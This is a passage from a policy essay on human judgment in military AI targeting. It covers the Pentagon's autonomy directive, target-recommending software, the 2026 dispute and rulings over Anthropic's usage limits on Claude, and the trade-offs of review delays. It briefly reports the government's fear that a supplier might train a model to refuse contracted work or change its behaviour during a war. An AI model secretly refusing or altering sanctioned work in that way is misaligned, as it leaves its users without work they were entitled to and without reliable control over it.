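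"Judgment" covers more than "control" would. A crew that fires a guided missile may have no control over it after launch, but somebody has judged that the target is worth hitting. The directive requires people to help decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require manual control. A commander could therefore comply by studying an area, deciding that an autonomous weapon may operate there for two hours, and letting it select its targets.

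"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. The argument is good up to a point, since a ship with under a minute to stop a missile needs a different rule from a staff choosing a building to bomb tomorrow. But the 2023 update left the word undefined, as the Arms Control Association noted, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the update a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, reports that the wording has also been central to the American position in United Nations talks, so the Pentagon probably had a reason to keep it.

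The Patriot programme had the same problem, because it required "positive human control" without defining the term. A flexible standard could work if the officials who approve each weapon had to record which decisions its operators will make and what information they will have. Without that record, it is very hard to show that a weapon fails to meet the standard.

The testing rules are much more specific. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its display easily. The readouts on *Vincennes* probably would not have met that standard. If the system changes, for instance through machine learning, the Pentagon must test it again.

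Some weapons also need senior approval, both before formal development begins and before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

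All these officials work inside the department. Congress has added some outside scrutiny by requiring notice of any waiver, notice within 30 days of any change to the directive, and a yearly report on autonomous weapons through 2029, but these requirements do not give it a veto. The directive also does not bind the rest of the government. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad.

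### Software that only recommends targets

The Department of Defense directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks buildings and sends the list to an officer is hard to call a weapon. The directive might cover it if it were part of a weapon, for example if it ran on a drone and guided the drone to its target. Otherwise the directive probably does not cover it, although the law of war still applies to anyone who acts on the list.

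Suppose a program recommends 40 buildings as targets in an hour, an officer approves each one in 90 seconds, and guided missiles destroy them. The missiles count as *semi-autonomous* because a human operator selected the targets. The directive's testing rules then apply to the missiles but not to the program, which did most of the selecting.

Extending the rule on retesting to such programs would address a failure that Israeli officers described in Lavender, whose settings the army kept changing after testing the program. A rule like the directive's would have required a new test after each significant change. A full weapons test takes too long for software that staff adjust from week to week, but five people can check a fresh sample of 300 names in ten hours if each name takes ten minutes.

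For now, commanders set most of the limits on this software. They decide the threshold for an alert, the number of targets each officer reviews and the checks that come before a strike. This is useful because they know the situation and can adapt the limits to it. But the same commanders usually also need more targets, which gives them a reason to loosen the limits.

### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed another kind of limit by issuing an AI strategy that ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order appears in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes it in her August ruling on the Anthropic dispute, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

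The strategy left Directive 3000.09 in place but stopped suppliers from adding restrictions beyond the law, so the remaining limits come from Congress, the courts and the department. "Lawful" is a broad category, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite its own directive as long as it tells Congress.

The Pentagon had asked Anthropic for such a clause before the strategy. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the company's language model, since 2024. The terms for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked the company to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept these two prohibitions.

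The company argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake would be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

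Hegseth saw the conditions as an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. His office is one of those that must approve autonomous weapons. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also said that at a meeting in December the company's leaders had expected the department to call them "in real time" for any exception to the two limits. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to it.

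Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic said it wanted the disputed uses, but they disagreed about who would decide if that changed. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that the department is not publicly known to have put any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

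### Two designations and two rulings

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March.

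Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that there were two designations, under two statutes. Judge Lin's injunction in March and the appeals court's refusal in April to suspend the ban concerned different designations, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the refusal undid the injunction.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 27 August | 25 September |
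| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law is about adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system | Yes, because the company can influence what the model will do, whatever its motive |
| Did the government punish the company for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that the government's actions did not look like fear of a saboteur. Hegseth had just threatened to treat the company as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". By August the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. Nobody disputed that the company could not see the department's prompts and could not change or shut down a model once it was in place.

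The appeals judges looked at an earlier stage and thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant.

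Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is "honest and upfront" about the limits it enforces does not pose this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News report. Her objection is strong because Anthropic had put its conditions in the contract, whereas a saboteur hides what he has done to a system. The majority answers that an open restriction can still stop a system from working when a commander needs it.

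The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on department work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were already preparing to move all classified work to other models by October.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026)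 thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces Michael's remarks to CNBC on 20 November, in which he said Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's general usage policy does prohibit designing weapons. But according to the undisputed facts in Judge Lin's order, the company had agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions for the department, and the talks broke down over those two.

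### Whether a supplier may limit a commander

The rulings decide whether the government could punish Anthropic under particular statutes, but not how much say a supplier should have over the use of its product. A supplier can influence a commander by refusing to sell, attaching conditions to a sale, or training a model to behave in a certain way.

Hardly anyone objects to a supplier's refusal to sell. Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. Judge Lin wrote that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. As long as that is true, a commander loses access to one tool when a company refuses, but keeps the same authority.

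Some conditions that suppliers place on the use of their products are like the maximum load in a helicopter's manual, which does not put the manufacturer in the chain of command. Anthropic's condition on autonomous warfare was mostly like this, because it was based on what the company's tests showed Claude could do. But "lethal autonomous warfare" has to be interpreted, unlike a numerical load limit. Suppose drones attack a base at night, and the commander wants a model to assign interceptors without asking for approval each time. Shooting down drones may not count as lethal because they carry no crew, but one of the aircraft on the screen might have a pilot. If only the company can interpret the condition, the commander has to telephone a civilian during the attack to ask whether this use is allowed.

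If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, he had good reason to object to that. The contract could instead have let the commander interpret the condition at the time and let the supplier dispute that interpretation afterwards. This would have kept the warning about reliability without giving the supplier a place in the decision.

Anthropic's surveillance condition was also partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But it was partly based on the company's view that the law had fallen behind. Elected officials have a better claim than a supplier to decide what the law should allow, though Anthropic can reasonably decline to take part in the meantime.

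The appeals judges' best point was about training. A model's training affects what it will do, and a commander cannot read that influence as he or she could read a contract. A supplier that has publicly objected to a use may also have more reason to train against it. But the government conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An "any lawful use" clause removes written restrictions but not those that come from training, because the company that signs it still chooses the training data, and with it how a model weighs a sailor's life against the risk of a wider war.

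Testing by someone other than the supplier is the obvious safeguard. The department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for use. But at a hearing in July, government lawyers called such models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not fully evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). If the lawyers are right, commanders have little basis for calibrated trust in any such model, whoever trained it.

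### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and some governments want a stricter standard than "appropriate judgment". They call it "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Its supporters generally want the people who use a weapon to understand it and where it will operate, have time to step in, and answer for the result. This comes close to requiring that users have time, independent information and a real power to refuse.

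A careful decision to release the weapon that operates over an area for two hours may be enough to satisfy the American directive. Most versions of meaningful human control would also require the commander to know roughly what it would hit and to be able to stop it.

The US government has replied that automation can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. This may well be true of some weapons, but someone must still decide what counts as a target, because an accurate missile will hit the wrong building if it is aimed there. But "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate" until someone specifies how much time and what information a person needs.

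Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, and by March 2026 the talks had produced proposals but no binding rule. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban. The United States does not support one and has instead promoted a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. A ban on autonomous weapons might not have affected Lavender, since a person formally approved each strike.

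### What a slower decision costs

On 16 September 2026, a congressional commission held a hearing on AI in targeting, months after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in which outdated data reportedly played a part. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Most of the ways to make that approval more meaningful take time.

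Delay can also kill people. A missile launcher that escapes during a check may fire at a town an hour later. Let $p$ be the share of recommended targets that are right, $c$ the chance that a check catches a wrong one, and $q$ the chance that a real target escapes because of the check. Let $W$ be the harm from striking a wrong target and $M$ the harm from losing a real one. Leaving aside real targets that the check wrongly clears, it does more good than harm if

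$$(1-p)\,c\,W > p\,q\,M$$

Suppose 90 per cent of the targets are right, the check catches half of the mistakes, and the two kinds of harm are equal. The check is then worthwhile if fewer than about one real target in 18 escapes. Checking a warehouse easily meets that condition, because the warehouse will still be there in an hour. A mobile launcher may be gone by then, and an incoming missile certainly does not allow an hour's delay. In the invented district from the first section, where only 15 per cent of flags were right, the same check would be worthwhile even if every real target escaped. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on how accurate the list is, and its users often do not know that.

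The reform that would cause the least delay is to set in advance which decisions stay human. It adds no delay during an attack when the rules leave the decision to the machine, such as shooting down a missile over open sea. Reserved decisions are delayed by the time it takes to reach the right person. Opponents can point to the Air Force's restriction on Patriot crews in 2003, which Hawley thought left the batteries almost useless. That is a good argument for reserving fewer decisions and giving them to someone close by. Reserving a decision for a human also achieves little by itself, as the 20-second checks in Gaza suggest.

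A minimum review time deals with that more directly. In the invented district, a team of five reviewers would get through the 118 flagged buildings in about 35 minutes at 90 seconds each, and in almost four hours at ten minutes each. The objection is that some of the 18 real missile stores will have been emptied by then. An exemption for targets about to move would answer this, but units would soon claim it for nearly every target, so somebody would have to count the exemptions. An officer can also spend ten minutes looking at a screen without checking anything. A cap on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour would be harder to evade, and headquarters would have to add reviewers if it wanted more strikes.

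Recording reasons takes less time. If an officer needs two minutes to explain each approval, 20 approvals take 40 minutes, or eight minutes if five officers share the work. Two minutes can still be too long when troops are under fire, so the officer could then record the reason by voice and write it up later. The bigger danger is that officers will paste in the same sentence every time or ask a chatbot to write it. Requiring one fact that did not come from the recommending software would help. Refusals should not need longer explanations than approvals, or the rule will push officers towards approving.

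An independent check catches more mistakes than any of these, but it may put other people at risk. A drone that goes back to photograph a building again is no longer watching the road ahead of a convoy. This is the strongest form of the argument that delay leads to deaths, because the soldiers in the convoy had no part in the decision. Commanders could reserve new photographs for targets where the existing evidence is old or comes from a single source. Looking up the date of the last image takes a few seconds and doesn't require a drone.

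Auditing strikes afterwards does not delay them. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, 5 per cent of them on wrong targets, and investigators examine 100 chosen at random. They should find about five mistakes, and the chance of finding none is about 0.45 per cent. Critics may object that commanders who expect an audit will hesitate when they ought to fire. Auditors could reduce this risk by also examining cases where a commander waited and a real target escaped, and by recording what the target went on to do. These records would supply figures for $q$ and $M$, which both sides of the debate now have to guess. An audit comes too late for people already hit by mistake, but it may prevent the same error in later strikes.

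### What Congress could require

Commanders could adopt any of these rules immediately, but they could drop them just as quickly when they need more targets. Congress could make the rules last, but by April 2026 it had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service. It could put Directive 3000.09 into law, require more notifications or restrict funds. A Senate bill would also address incident reports from the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

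If Congress put the directive into law, a defence secretary could not weaken it alone. But unless Congress also extended the directive to software that recommends targets, that software would remain outside it. Congress's control of the budget may be more useful in the short run, because the Pentagon wants to spend much more on command software of this kind. Congress could withhold part of that money until inspectors outside the chain of command had audited a random sample of strikes and counted both the wrong targets hit and the real targets that escaped.
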